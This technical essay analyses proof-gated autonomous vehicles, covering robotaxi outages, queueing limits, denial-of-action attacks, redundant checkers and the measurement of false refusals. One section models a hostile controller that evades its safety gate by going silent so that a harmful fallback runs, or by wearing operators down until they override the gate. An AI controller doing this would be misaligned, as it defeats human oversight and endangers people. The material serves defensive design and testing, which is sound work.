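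Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it has per remote operator. Most of the detail comes from the company and city officials, and there is no independent reconstruction like the one Exponent made of the Cruise accident.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith saw the jams as a reason to tighten the definition of a minimal risk condition, and wrote that he had been pushing for four years to add a minimum requirement to it. In his view, a system properly counts as level 4 if it either keeps moving safely while it waits for remote help or reaches a minimal risk condition. A car that pauses in a junction does neither, unless the definition is so loose that any stationary car meets it.

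### How a shared confirmer saturates

The number of assistants busy at any moment is

*A* = *N* · *r* · *s*

where *N* is the number of cars, *r* the rate at which each car sends requests and *s* the time an assistant needs for each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet has 800 cars and a request takes 30 seconds. If each car sends one request an hour, *A* is 6.7, so the company needs at least 7 assistants. If each car sends one every five minutes, *A* is 80.

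Even on the normal day, seven assistants are too few. Requests arrive at random, and seven assistants who are busy 95% of the time have little spare time to clear a backlog when several requests arrive close together. The standard queueing formula (for random arrivals and varying handling times) gives an average wait of about 78 seconds. With ten assistants, it falls to under 2 seconds.

During the power cut, going from seven assistants to ten hardly helps. Seven can answer 840 requests an hour, but the fleet would send 9,600 if every car were driving. Because a waiting car sends no further requests, the queue levels off with 70 cars driving and 730 standing still (including the 7 getting an answer), each for 52 minutes. With ten assistants, 700 cars stand still for 35 minutes each.

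A fleet can therefore seem to cope for hours and then jam suddenly. Ten assistants can keep up, apart from occasional delays when requests bunch together, as long as each car sends no more than one request every 40 minutes. Above that rate, delays last until demand falls. Stopped cars also slow the traffic around them, which creates more unusual situations that the other cars need to ask about. An answer that arrives after 52 minutes is out of date because the junction has changed, so the assistant has to look again.

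A shared prover has the same weakness, with much less time to spare. Suppose 800 vans need 8,000 proofs a second from a server that can produce 10,000. Heavy traffic then doubles the work per proof, which cuts capacity to 5,000. The backlog grows by 3,000 jobs a second, and after half a second each new job waits 0.3 seconds. If proofs expire after 0.3 seconds and the server takes jobs in order of arrival, every job that arrives from then on produces a useless proof, even though the server is running at full capacity. If the server instead discards jobs it cannot finish in time, it still delivers up to 5,000 usable proofs a second.

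Reducing the number of questions works better than answering them faster. Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and it can mark a region as having a power cut so that cars there need fewer confirmations. In a proof-gated fleet, the power cut would be a premise shared by many proofs, so one person could confirm it once for 800 provers. But a mistaken entry would affect all 800 vans, so the premise should permit as little as possible. For example, it could let a van treat a signal as a four-way stop only if the van's own cameras also show that the signal is dark.

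SFCTA reports that the surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and that one response to the city took almost an hour. A fallback that relies on phoning the operator needs its own line and staff, or it will fail along with the confirmations.

### The halt in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police called it a "system failure" and said that nobody was hurt, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. The doors opened, but some passengers were reluctant to get out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Carscoops (2026) puts the number of cars at about 200 and mentions several collisions. It also quotes a journalist's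 account of a passenger who needed 30 minutes to reach a customer representative.

Reports give two explanations for why the cars stopped. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot, but it cites no source. Carscoops cites an unnamed source who said Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* presents the same claim as a preliminary finding of the investigation and credits Nikkei Asia and Reuters.

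The evidence does not settle what caused the stoppage. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that a support agent told one passenger there was a network fault. Support agents may not know the cause of a fault within minutes, however. The article also reports that Baidu had not disclosed the cause by early September, although cars had returned to some outlying districts in August.

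The two explanations call for different repairs. If the link failed, each car followed its rule for silence, and that rule should have taken it somewhere better than a traffic lane. If the engineers sent an order to stop, the cars obeyed it regardless of where they were. A proof gate would help with the second fault only if it required a stop order, like any other command, to have a plan that ends somewhere acceptable. Many designers would be tempted to exempt stop orders because stopping looks like the safe choice.

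After the Baidu outage, China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed people cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). 凤凰网 describes a draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, that would require a vehicle to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

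### Five targets for denial of action

Denial of action is an attack that makes a device stop or degrade by depriving it of accepted proofs. The attacker does not need to forge a proof, break the checker or know any mathematics. Sorting these attacks by target is useful because each target needs its own defence.

| Target | What happens at the device | Accident with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
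| The channel | Nothing arrives, or a false stop order does | Radio outage |
| The prover | Commands come without proofs, or proofs come late | Overloaded server |
| The checker's time | Good proofs wait behind useless ones | Faulty program that sends everything many times |
| The sensors that supply premises | The readings rule out too little for a proof to succeed | Fog, dirt or glare |
| The surroundings | No valid proof exists | Fallen tree |

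The device usually cannot tell an attack from an accident, and in the first seconds it does not need to. The difference matters later because accidents happen at random moments, while an attacker can wait until the van is in the worst place and repeat the attack as soon as the van recovers.

In August 2023, someone attacked a Polish railway radio channel by transmitting false "radio-stop" signals near Szczecin, stopping more than 20 trains. Similar incidents followed elsewhere over the next few days. The signal is part of the railways' older radio system and makes every train within range apply its emergency brakes. It has no authentication, so a train cannot verify who sent it. No one was hurt, because a train standing on a signalled track is fairly safe. The signal lacks authentication because a railway worker who sees a danger on the line has to be able to stop every train nearby at once,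 and a check would take time and might fail.

An attacker can overload a prover without touching the van. If vans share a server for proofs, the attacker can keep it busy with other work. Even a prover inside the van can run out of time if somebody arranges a scene that is hard to reason about, because the search can take unpredictably long. Finding such scenes on purpose would probably take some knowledge of the prover.

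The checker's time is easier to protect because checking is fast and predictable, but the checker often shares a computer with untrusted programs. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, tested this danger on a small quadcopter. ("DoS" stands for denial of service, and a UAV is a drone.) They ran the untrusted flight controller in a container, a walled-off part of the operating system, and a simple safety controller outside it, both on a four-core Raspberry Pi. The container could use only one core and received sensor data as messages rather than directly from the sensors.

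Despite those limits, a program in the container made the drone drift and crash by using up the computer's memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read and write memory), even though the program never left its own core. When the researchers also capped the container's memory access, the drone wobbled briefly and then steadied.

A monitor outside the container handled two further attacks. It switched to the safety controller if the untrusted one sent nothing for too long or if the drone's tilt strayed too far from its target. In one flight, the researchers shut down the untrusted controller, which triggered the first rule. In another, a program flooded the safety side with messages. The framework also limits the message rate, but the drone flew in widening circles until the tilt rule triggered the switch that saved it.

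Chen and colleagues present one flight path for each case, flown indoors with camera-based positioning, and assume that no attacker can break out of the container. The experiment shows convincingly that a program can starve a safety controller through a shared resource that the designer forgot to limit. It provides weaker evidence that processor, memory and messages are the only such resources.

In 2017, attackers who had broken into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia targeted the checker itself. They put malicious software, later named Triton, on the safety controllers that shut the process down when it leaves its limits. In August, some of the controllers entered a failed safe state and shut down the plant. The security company FireEye found that a validation check between redundant processors had failed. It concluded that the attackers probably had not meant to cause the shutdown and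 were developing the ability to do physical damage.

The trip exposed the malware, so this unwanted stop was useful. But the plant had already tripped in June. Engineers blamed an equipment fault and restarted it, and the attackers kept their access for another two months. A proof gate should therefore record the reason for each stop, and somebody should examine the unexplained ones. An attacker could defeat this review by causing so many harmless stops that people stop examining them.

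Attacks on sensors can produce both kinds of error. If someone blinds a camera, more states fit the readings, so fewer commands have proofs. If someone feeds the camera a false picture of an empty road, the van may drive into something because a correct proof rested on a false premise. A second sensor protects against this, because the attacker has to deceive both. But if the van needs a clear view from both, this defence against false acceptances makes denial of action easier, because disturbing either sensor is enough to stop the van.

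In July 2023, activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise to protest against the spread of robotaxis. The cars stood still until somebody took the cones off. The software was working properly, since there is good reason not to drive with an unknown object on the bonnet.

### A controller can choose the fallback by staying silent

A proof gate exists because nobody trusts the controller, so the designer should assume that the controller may be hostile. The gate limits which commands it can send, but no gate can force it to send any. At every step, then, the controller can choose from

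{every command with an accepted proof} ∪ {the fallback}

and it selects the fallback by sending nothing, or by attaching a worthless proof. The fallback must therefore meet the same specification as the commands. If it does not, the gate has a hole that the controller can use at any moment.

Suppose the specification forbids the van to stop on a railway crossing, but the fallback is to brake at once. The gate will reject a command to stop on the rails. However, a hostile controller can get proofs accepted for driving up to and onto the crossing, then stop sending them. The fallback then stops the van in front of a train, even though the checker made no mistakes.

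Accident statistics don't show the risk of a deliberate attack. If the van spends 3 seconds of each hour on crossings and proofs fail at random once in 100 hours, a failure will happen while it is on a crossing once in 120,000 hours. A hostile controller can cause one at the first crossing. So the designer cannot justify a bad fallback by arguing that it will rarely run in a bad place.

Stored plans solve this problem, as they do for late proofs, if "permanently safe" covers the whole specification, including limits on obstruction. The controller can still stop sending proofs, but doing so now leads only to an outcome that the checker has approved.

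A controller can also alternate between sending good commands and sending nothing, which makes the van brake repeatedly, even though each brake application may be within the limits. To prevent this, the specification needs limits over longer periods, such as a maximum number of hard stops per hour. Once the van reaches such a limit, it should stay in a reduced mode until somebody has looked at it.

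A controller that causes enough refusals may also wear down the operators until they override the gate. It can then issue its intended command without a proof. A specification cannot force a controller to perform its task, such as delivering parcels. If the task matters, as with a ventilator, the device needs a second controller that can perform it.

### What the defences leave open

A van that carries its own prover does not depend on the channel or a shared server. However, the prover needs processors, power and cooling, and one small enough to fit in a van will find some proofs too late that a data centre would have found in time. The vans may also share a fault, since they run the same software. If one van's prover fails on a scene, the others will fail on it too, though not usually at the same moment. A sensible compromise is to use the local prover for slow driving and stopping, and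 the server for the rest. A van that loses the link then has to slow down, but it can still get off the road.

A device can use proofs fetched in advance to keep working through an outage, just as it can use longer stored plans when several proofs in a row arrive late. This works best where the surroundings change little. For example, a warehouse robot in an aisle closed to people could carry proofs for its whole route. In traffic, proofs go out of date within seconds, so an attacker can outlast the stored supply by jamming the radio for longer than that. Fetching ahead also adds load. If every van in a fleet requests extra proofs after a storm warning, the requests may cause the overload they were meant to guard against.

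Limiting checking time is the least demanding defence. The checker gives up on any proof after a fixed amount of work, so one enormous proof cannot block it. If checking time grows in proportion to length, a limit on length is enough. But the checker will refuse some correct proofs for being too long, and then the prover has to find a shorter one or the controller has to propose a simpler command.

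The bound does not stop a flood of short certificates. If each check takes 5 milliseconds, a valid certificate behind 200 useless ones waits a full second. The checker should run the quickest tests first, such as whether the certificate refers to a recent sensor reading, and then take certificates from the van's own controller before all others. A proof needs no signature to be valid, but a signature is a quick way to decide which proof to check first. If the van's own controller sends the flood, it delays only its own commands, which has the same effect as staying silent.

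Authenticated stop commands would have blocked the false signals in Poland. They carry a cryptographic signature that only authorised senders can produce, and a number or time stamp so that nobody can replay an old one. Three problems remain:

- An attacker can still jam the channel, and if the device stops after a period of silence, jamming has much the same effect as a forged order.
- A genuine order may fail because of a lost key or a wrong clock. For a stop order this may be worse than a false alarm, so a device could treat an unsigned order as a reason to slow down and a signed one as a reason to stop.
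- An authorised sender can make a mistake. If the Wuhan cars did stop on the orders of Baidu's engineers, a signature would have changed nothing.

Rate limits cap how many requests the system accepts from each source. They protect it from a single noisy sender but help less in a real emergency, when every sender has a good reason to ask. The surge in San Francisco was genuine, and a limit would only have moved the waiting cars from one queue to another. Ranking the requests helps, because a car in a junction can then get an answer before one at the kerb. But a hostile controller could always claim that its car is in a junction, so the ranking has to use data that the controller cannot alter.

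Diverse channels, such as two mobile networks and a satellite link, make jamming harder and ordinary outages rarer. Designers need to test whether the channels are independent, because two networks may share a mast, a cable or an electricity supply. On 20 December the same power cut knocked out the traffic signals, disabled phone service and shut down facilities at Waymo. It increased the demand for remote help while weakening the means of providing it. A designer can look for such shared causes by asking what would happen to each channel in a city-wide power cut, an earthquake or a flood.

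Staggering responses keeps the vehicles in a fleet from all acting at once. When a link returns after an outage, 800 vans that reconnect at random moments over a minute make about 13 connections a second instead of 800 at once. Vans on one street can head for different parking places, and Waymo brought its cars back to their depots in waves. Orders can go out in stages too. If an order to stop goes to 8 vans first and to the other 792 two minutes later, somebody has two minutes to cancel a mistaken order before it reaches more than 1% of the fleet. But if the vans have a dangerous defect, the delay leaves 792 of them driving for two more minutes.

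Staggering must never delay a stop that a van needs for its own safety. A van can delay its response only for as long as its stored plan allows, which may be no time at all if the van is close behind a lorry.

### Why control of the surroundings is usually enough to force a stop

None of these defences would have moved the cars with cones on their bonnets, because the gate requires proof that a command is safe in every state that fits the sensor readings. An attacker who can produce readings that fit even one state in which the command is unsafe can therefore block it, whether or not the danger is real.

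If the van's sensors cannot tell a cardboard figure of a child at the edge of the road from a real child, a gate that lets the van drive on past the cardboard would also let it drive on past the child. Better sensors help, because a thermal camera can show that the figure is cold. They do not help if the attacker stands in front of the van, since the van must not drive into a person, whatever their motives.

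Human drivers are open to the same attack, but few people want to stand in traffic, the police may remove those who do, and a driver may threaten or bluff. Robotaxis can't threaten or bluff, and people know it. In 2024, men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo car to harass the woman inside. Staying stopped was safe in the sense of J3016, but it did not keep her safe. A van with passengers could have a second plan ready, such as reversing slowly if the road behind is clear, though two attackers could block that too.

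The designer can still influence how many devices one attacker can stop. A cone stops one car, and someone has to be there to place it. The false radio signals stopped more than 20 trains, and a central server failure can stop a whole fleet. It is reasonable to accept the risk from cones and concentrate on the risk from the server.

Even a cone on one car's bonnet can affect other cars if responding to it uses a shared resource. Suppose a remote assistant needs five minutes to look at the pictures, decide what is on the bonnet and send somebody to remove it. Seven assistants can then deal with 84 cones an hour, but at that rate they have no time to answer any other car in the fleet.

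## Testing the fallback and measuring false refusals

An attacker needs only one moment in the task when the fallback does harm. Whoever approves a device should ask for tests that search for such moments. They should also ask how often the gate refuses safe commands, because people bypass a gate that keeps blocking their work.

The tests have to use the complete machine. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among components that each work correctly. For example, a checker that passes every test on its own may still share a fuse with the brake controller.

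### Eight tests, in order

| Test | What the testers do | The device fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove | Drop every proof from a chosen moment on | It breaks a safety limit or has no stored plan to run |
| 2. Delay | Deliver proofs just before and just after the deadline, singly and in long runs | It uses a proof that is too late, or starts its fallback too late |
| 3. Corrupt | Flip bits, cut certificates short, replay old ones, attach correct proofs of other statements | It acts on any of them, or the checker hangs |
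| 4. Expire | Withhold renewals, then stop the clock that times the validity window | It goes on using an expired proof |
| 5. Kill the checker | Crash it, freeze it, and interrupt it while it is storing a new plan | The actuators get no command, an unproved one or half a plan |
| 6. Cut power and network | Cut each alone, then both together | The load drops, the machine falls over, or the fallback needs what is missing |
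| 7. Many at once | Give a whole fleet the same fault | One device's fallback depends on help that the others have used up |
| 8. Return to service | Restore everything, in good and bad conditions | It moves before it should, or keeps switching back and forth |

Testers should run the first six tests in every phase of the task, both at random moments and at the worst moment they can find. For the arm with the gear housing, the worst moment is probably when the housing hangs over the technician, played here by a dummy. Most runs can be simulated, with enough on the real machine to show that the simulation is accurate.

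The record has to include what happened to the load and the dummy, because stopping the arm within 0.2 seconds is not enough for a pass. Even a prompt stop can do harm, for instance by spilling a hot drink, as *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes.

For the delay test, the slowest response matters more than the average. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a safety filter that took 5.5 to 5.7 milliseconds on average to process and send a command, but 22.2 milliseconds at worst. A deadline of twice the average would have been too short for the slowest command.

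The corruption test should include near misses. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a mathematics paper with a machine-checked proof, describes a test in which someone changed a constant in the statement from 0.0005811 to 0.0005812, and the checking tool rejected the proof because it no longer matched. For the van, a near miss might be a proof that assumes 35.3 metres of free road when the sensors report 35.2.

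The test of the 800-van fleet needs only 20 real vans if a simulator sends the servers and the remote operators the requests that the other 780 would have sent. The testers should also phone the operator's emergency line during the test and measure how long it takes someone to answer.

Testers should also test the return to service under hostile conditions. They should try to hand over control of the van at 20 m/s with 30 metres of free road, and the gate must reject the handover. They should also put a dummy under a stationary van and restore its proofs, and the van must not move.

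If *n* independent runs produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 600 clean runs, this bound is 0.5%. Reaching one in a billion would take three billion runs, so Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient at that level and also demand a thorough understanding of the design. The tests are still worth doing because a single failure can show that this understanding was wrong.

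### Periodic testing

A fallback can also break after it has passed every test. The small controller beside the van's brakes never runs a stored plan during ordinary driving, so a corroded connector there causes no symptoms until a proof fails to arrive. Emergency shutdown valves in process plants have the same problem, because they stand open for years and can stick. Plant operators therefore test the valves on a schedule. The industry calls this a "proof test", but it doesn't involve mathematical proofs, so "periodic testing" is clearer.

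Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate λ and a test every *T* hours finds all of them. On average a fault goes unnoticed for half an interval, so the probability that the fallback is broken when the device needs it is about λ*T*/2. If the van's fallback breaks once in 10,000 hours of driving, that probability is about 10% with a test every 2,000 hours and 0.04% with a test every 8 hours.

Fully closing a shutdown valve stops production, so operators often test it by moving it only partway while the plant runs. This shows whether the valve is stuck, but not whether it shuts tightly. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by an industry group, lists failure to close as 32% of a typical shutdown valve's failures and internal leakage as 15%. A timed full stroke and a visual inspection together find 85% of the failures, but leakage needs a separate test.

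If the regular test finds only a share *c* of the faults, and an overhaul every *T*₂ hours finds the rest, the probability becomes

λ · (*c* · *T*₁ + (1 − *c*) · *T*₂) / 2

where *T*₁ is the interval between regular tests. For the van, with a daily test that finds 85% and an overhaul every 2,000 hours, this comes to 1.5%, nearly 40 times the figure for a perfect daily test. Testing more often would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from faults that the daily test cannot find.

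The workshop's main example is a system with three pressure sensors, a logic unit and two valves. If the tests find every fault, the system cuts the risk by a factor of 717. With realistic tests, the factor is 295, and the valves account for about 80% of the remaining failure probability, while the logic unit accounts for less than 0.1%. These figures cover only random hardware faults, not software errors, but they suggest that testing a device's brakes matters more than testing its proof checker.

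The van can test much of its fallback at the last stop of the day, in the depot, where the gate could withhold a proof and let the stored plan bring the van to rest. This tests the timer, memory, small controller and brakes together, but not hard braking on a wet road. The test mode should end automatically, because leaving the depot with the gate still in test mode is worse than skipping the test.

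### The arithmetic of redundant checkers

A false refusal rate is easy to misstate. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines the equivalent for software agents as the probability that a gate alters an action, given that the proposed action complied with the rules. For a proof-gated device, then:

*q* = P(the gate refuses | the command is safe)

*p* = P(the gate accepts | the command is unsafe)

The share of refusals that are needless differs from *q*, the share of safe commands that the gate refuses. If *q* is 0.001 and one command in a million is unsafe, the gate passes 99.9% of safe commands, but about 999 in every 1,000 refusals are needless.

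Neither rate is enough to judge a gate on its own, since a gate that refuses everything has a *p* of 0 but a *q* of 1. The transparency theorem describes the opposite ideal, in which *q* is 0.

Adding checkers improves one rate or the other, depending on how they vote. Suppose each checker errs independently, with *q* = 0.001 and *p* = 0.0001, and the van submits 36,000 safe commands an hour.

| Rule | Name in IEC 61508 | Refuses a safe command | Needless refusals by the van | Passes an unsafe command |
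|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 1oo1 | *q* = 0.001 | 36 an hour | *p* = 1 in 10,000 |
| Both must accept | 1oo2 | 2*q* − *q*² ≈ 0.002 | 72 an hour | *p*² = 1 in 100 million |
| Either may accept | 2oo2 | *q*² = 0.000001 | 1 in 28 hours | 2*p* − *p*² ≈ 1 in 5,000 |
| Two of three must accept | 2oo3 | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ ≈ 0.000003 | 1 in 9 hours | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 1 in 33 million |

Two-of-three voting is the only rule here that improves both rates, so process plants often use it despite the cost of a third channel.

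IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, names voting arrangements by how many channels must *trip*, not how many must accept. If both checkers must accept a command, one refusal out of two is enough to stop it, so the arrangement is called "1oo2".

Part 6 of the standard has formulas for the probability that a safety system fails to act. Let *P* be that probability for one channel. According to Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, the independent part is about (4/3)*P*² for 1oo2 and 4*P*² for 2oo3. The second is three times the first, just as 3*p*² is three times *p*². (The 4/3 arises because the two channels' hidden faults both become more likely towards the end of the same test interval.)

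The standard has no formulas for spurious trips. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) supplies them by treating "do not trip without cause" as a second function of the same hardware. If each channel trips falsely at rate *s* and takes *M* hours to repair, the system's spurious trip rate is 2*s* for 1oo2, 2*s*²*M* for 2oo2 and 6*s*²*M* for 2oo3, ignoring shared causes. Again, the rate for 2oo3 is three times that of the best arrangement, here 2oo2, but far lower than that of a single channel.

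The match is imperfect because these formulas describe parts that stay broken until someone repairs them, whereas *p* and *q* describe errors on single commands. A checker with a stuck bit could repeat the same error ten times a second.

### When the checkers share a flaw

As with duplicated controllers, nearly all of the gain depends on independence. Suppose 10% of each checker's errors have a cause that affects every checker at once. With two checkers that must both accept, an unsafe command now gets through with probability

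0.1 · *p* + (0.9 · *p*)² ≈ 1 in 100,000

which is a thousand times worse than before. With two of three, the van's needless refusals rise from one in nine hours to nearly four an hour. In the 61508 Association's example, shared causes make up about nine-tenths of the failure probability of the two valves.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) studies this problem in gates for software agents. A set of rules missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1.4% of these actions. The paper proposes converting the measured joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. By that measure, the two checkers with 10% shared errors count as 1.25 independent checkers.

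Identical copies of a program share all of its flaws. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a case in Lean, a program for checking mathematics. The definition of a toy checker was changed, but the library compiled from the old version was kept. Lean then accepted a proof of a false statement. Three copies of the same build would all accept that proof.

Compiled checkers like these ran a hundred to a thousand times faster than Lean's trusted core, so a device with a tenth of a second per command would have a strong reason to use them. Testers should therefore check the gate after every software update by giving it statements they know to be false.

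Checkers that different people wrote from scratch are a real improvement. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent implementation in another programming language, both checked the proof about imaginary quadratic fields. This guards against a bug in either checker, but both use the same definitions, so neither can detect an error in them.

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) measured this limit on models of games. It compared a certificate checker written in Python with a procedure built on Lean. Both rejected all 12 invalid certificates. The Lean procedure also detected mismatches and reversed bounds that the Python checker missed, and a separate audit found six theorems that were true only because their premises could never hold. Neither method detected errors the researchers had put into the model's rules.

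If the van's model is based on dry tarmac but the road is wet, three flawless checkers will all accept the plan that would crash the van into the lorry. Only evidence from outside the proofs, such as a brake test, can reveal the mistake.

Voting among three checkers does little to reduce false refusals either, since most false refusals probably start before the checking stage. If the prover is late, none of the checkers has a proof to accept. A second prover helps more with late proofs, so the second checker can be used to guard against false acceptances.

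### What recent evaluations counted

Most published tests of gates focus on the unsafe actions they stop. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) provides the most informative measurement of the opposite error, refusing safe actions. Its filters are trained classifiers that don't use proofs, but they face the same trade-off as a gate between stopping unsafe actions and allowing safe ones.

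Mootz and colleagues built three filters to check the actions of a planner that uses camera images to steer a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. If a filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. The filters differ in what they retain from the image. When set to accept about 2% of hazardous actions, they refused between 16% and 32% of safe ones. Tightening the limit to 0.2% raised refusals of safe actions to between 28% and 67%.

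| Filter | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's own image features | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Features trained jointly for planning and safety | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate features trained for safety | 16% | 72% | 7% |

Some of these refusals are unavoidable for a given view of the world. Mootz and colleagues sorted the recorded actions into cells of similar readings and similar commands. A filter that gives one answer per cell can reject every recorded hazard only by also rejecting the safe actions in the same cells. The minimum share of safe actions it must refuse is therefore

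(safe actions in cells that also contain a hazard) / (all safe actions)

This minimum was about 45% for the best features and over 94% for the other two. The actual filters refused fewer because they could make distinctions within a cell and were allowed to miss 2% of hazards. A proof gate has a similar minimum because it has to cover every state that fits the sensor readings, so a better sensor can lower it but a faster prover cannot.

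The experiment also shows how an average can mislead. The filter on the planner's own features met its 2% limit overall, yet it accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused, because those features had lost the block. A buyer should ask for *p* and *q* separately for each phase of the task and each kind of hazard. (This was one maze and one planner, and the guarantee covered random actions, not the planner's.)

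Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a gate much closer to the design in question, since Lean checks each of a software agent's actions before it happens. The gate blocked 12 of 18 unsafe file operations, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Of the six that got through, the written rules permitted five, and a missing rule explained the sixth. The gate refused none of six permitted destructive actions, but with so small a sample, the true false-refusal rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. It also refused one harmless request to inspect a file, which is not included in that count because reading a file destroys nothing.

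*NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into gates for agents, and tests the gate by replaying it over finished customer-service runs that had succeeded without it. A language model judged that 21 of 43 refused calls in an airline task and 36 of 66 in a retail task were in fact permitted. About half of these refusals were therefore needless, though the judge may have been wrong in some cases. Calculating *q* would also require the number of all permitted calls.

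The measured rate of false refusals can depend on what counts as a refusal. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that its system blocked no harmless action in 45,000, but the system may still attach a warning to a harmless action or send it to a person for review, and neither counts as a block. This definition is fair for an e-mail, which can wait, but when a van is moving at 20 m/s, holding a command for review has the same effect as refusing it.

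Robot studies often report a filter's intervention rate. The filter for electrical switching changed the operator's command in 8.45% of control cycles in one equipment arrangement and 26.78% in another. The operator deliberately steered towards the wrong switch in every run, so many of those interventions were correct, and we can't calculate *q* from these rates.

An evaluation should report the rate of safe task completion along with *p* and *q*. Sah and Sah (2026) found in *The Verifier Tax* that enforcement stopped up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, agents recovered in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in complicated retail tasks. For physical machines, the choice of fallback can affect task completion. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), a robot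 that backed away after an intervention completed substantially more tasks than one that held still.

### Finding out whether a refusal was needless

The van's designers can measure *q* before the gate controls anything. They run the gate silently while people drive, record the commands it would have refused, and examine those cases. In 1,000 hours it checks 36 million commands. The absence of a crash does not prove that a command was safe, since a driver who passes a parked car too fast usually does not crash.

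A better check is to rerun the prover offline on each refusal, with an hour instead of a tenth of a second. If it finds a proof, the refusal was needless and the cause was lack of time. If it does not, engineers can try a more detailed model or a different backup plan. If these also yield no proof, the refusal was probably correct.

Measuring false refusals requires a log of the sensor readings, the command, the certificate, the stored plan and the reason for each refusal. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concluded that, for software agents, the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the record contains as on the language of the rules.

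### What standards and public data provide

UL 4600, the American standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles, requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured set of claims with reasoning and evidence for each. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that each clause states a requirement, followed by prompts about things the manufacturer might have forgotten. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that no human supervises the driving, so the safety case cannot rely on a driver to compensate for a bad fallback. The standard sets no pass mark for performance, so a manufacturer could choose its own limit on needless stops but would have to defend it.

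UN Regulation 157 is more concrete. It requires the manufacturer to document how the system responds to failures, and the approval authority to check the reaction to a simulated fault in at least one unit. The check does not cover several failures at once, which the San Francisco power cut caused. The vehicle must also record events such as requests to take over and the start of each minimum risk manoeuvre. These records show that a manoeuvre began, but not whether it was necessary.

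IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for process plants, requires a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function, though Ye notes that engineers often ignore this requirement. The same rule could apply to a proof-gated device, with a limit on needless stops per 1,000 hours in each phase of the task.

Outsiders cannot yet check such a limit for robotaxis from published stop counts. Waymo's filing on the power cut covers only one day and leaves out brief stops, so it omits moments when a car braked briefly for no good reason. A car that later drove on by itself may still have been right to wait at a dark junction, so its stop can't be assumed needless. Federal crash reports omit most needless stops, which cause no crash.

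A regulator could close much of this gap without publishing any video. It could draw 200 stops at random from a company's log and have independent reviewers judge each one. If they found 60 needless, the true share would be about 30%, give or take 6 percentage points. Anyone could then estimate the number of needless stops per hour from the total number of stops and the hours driven.
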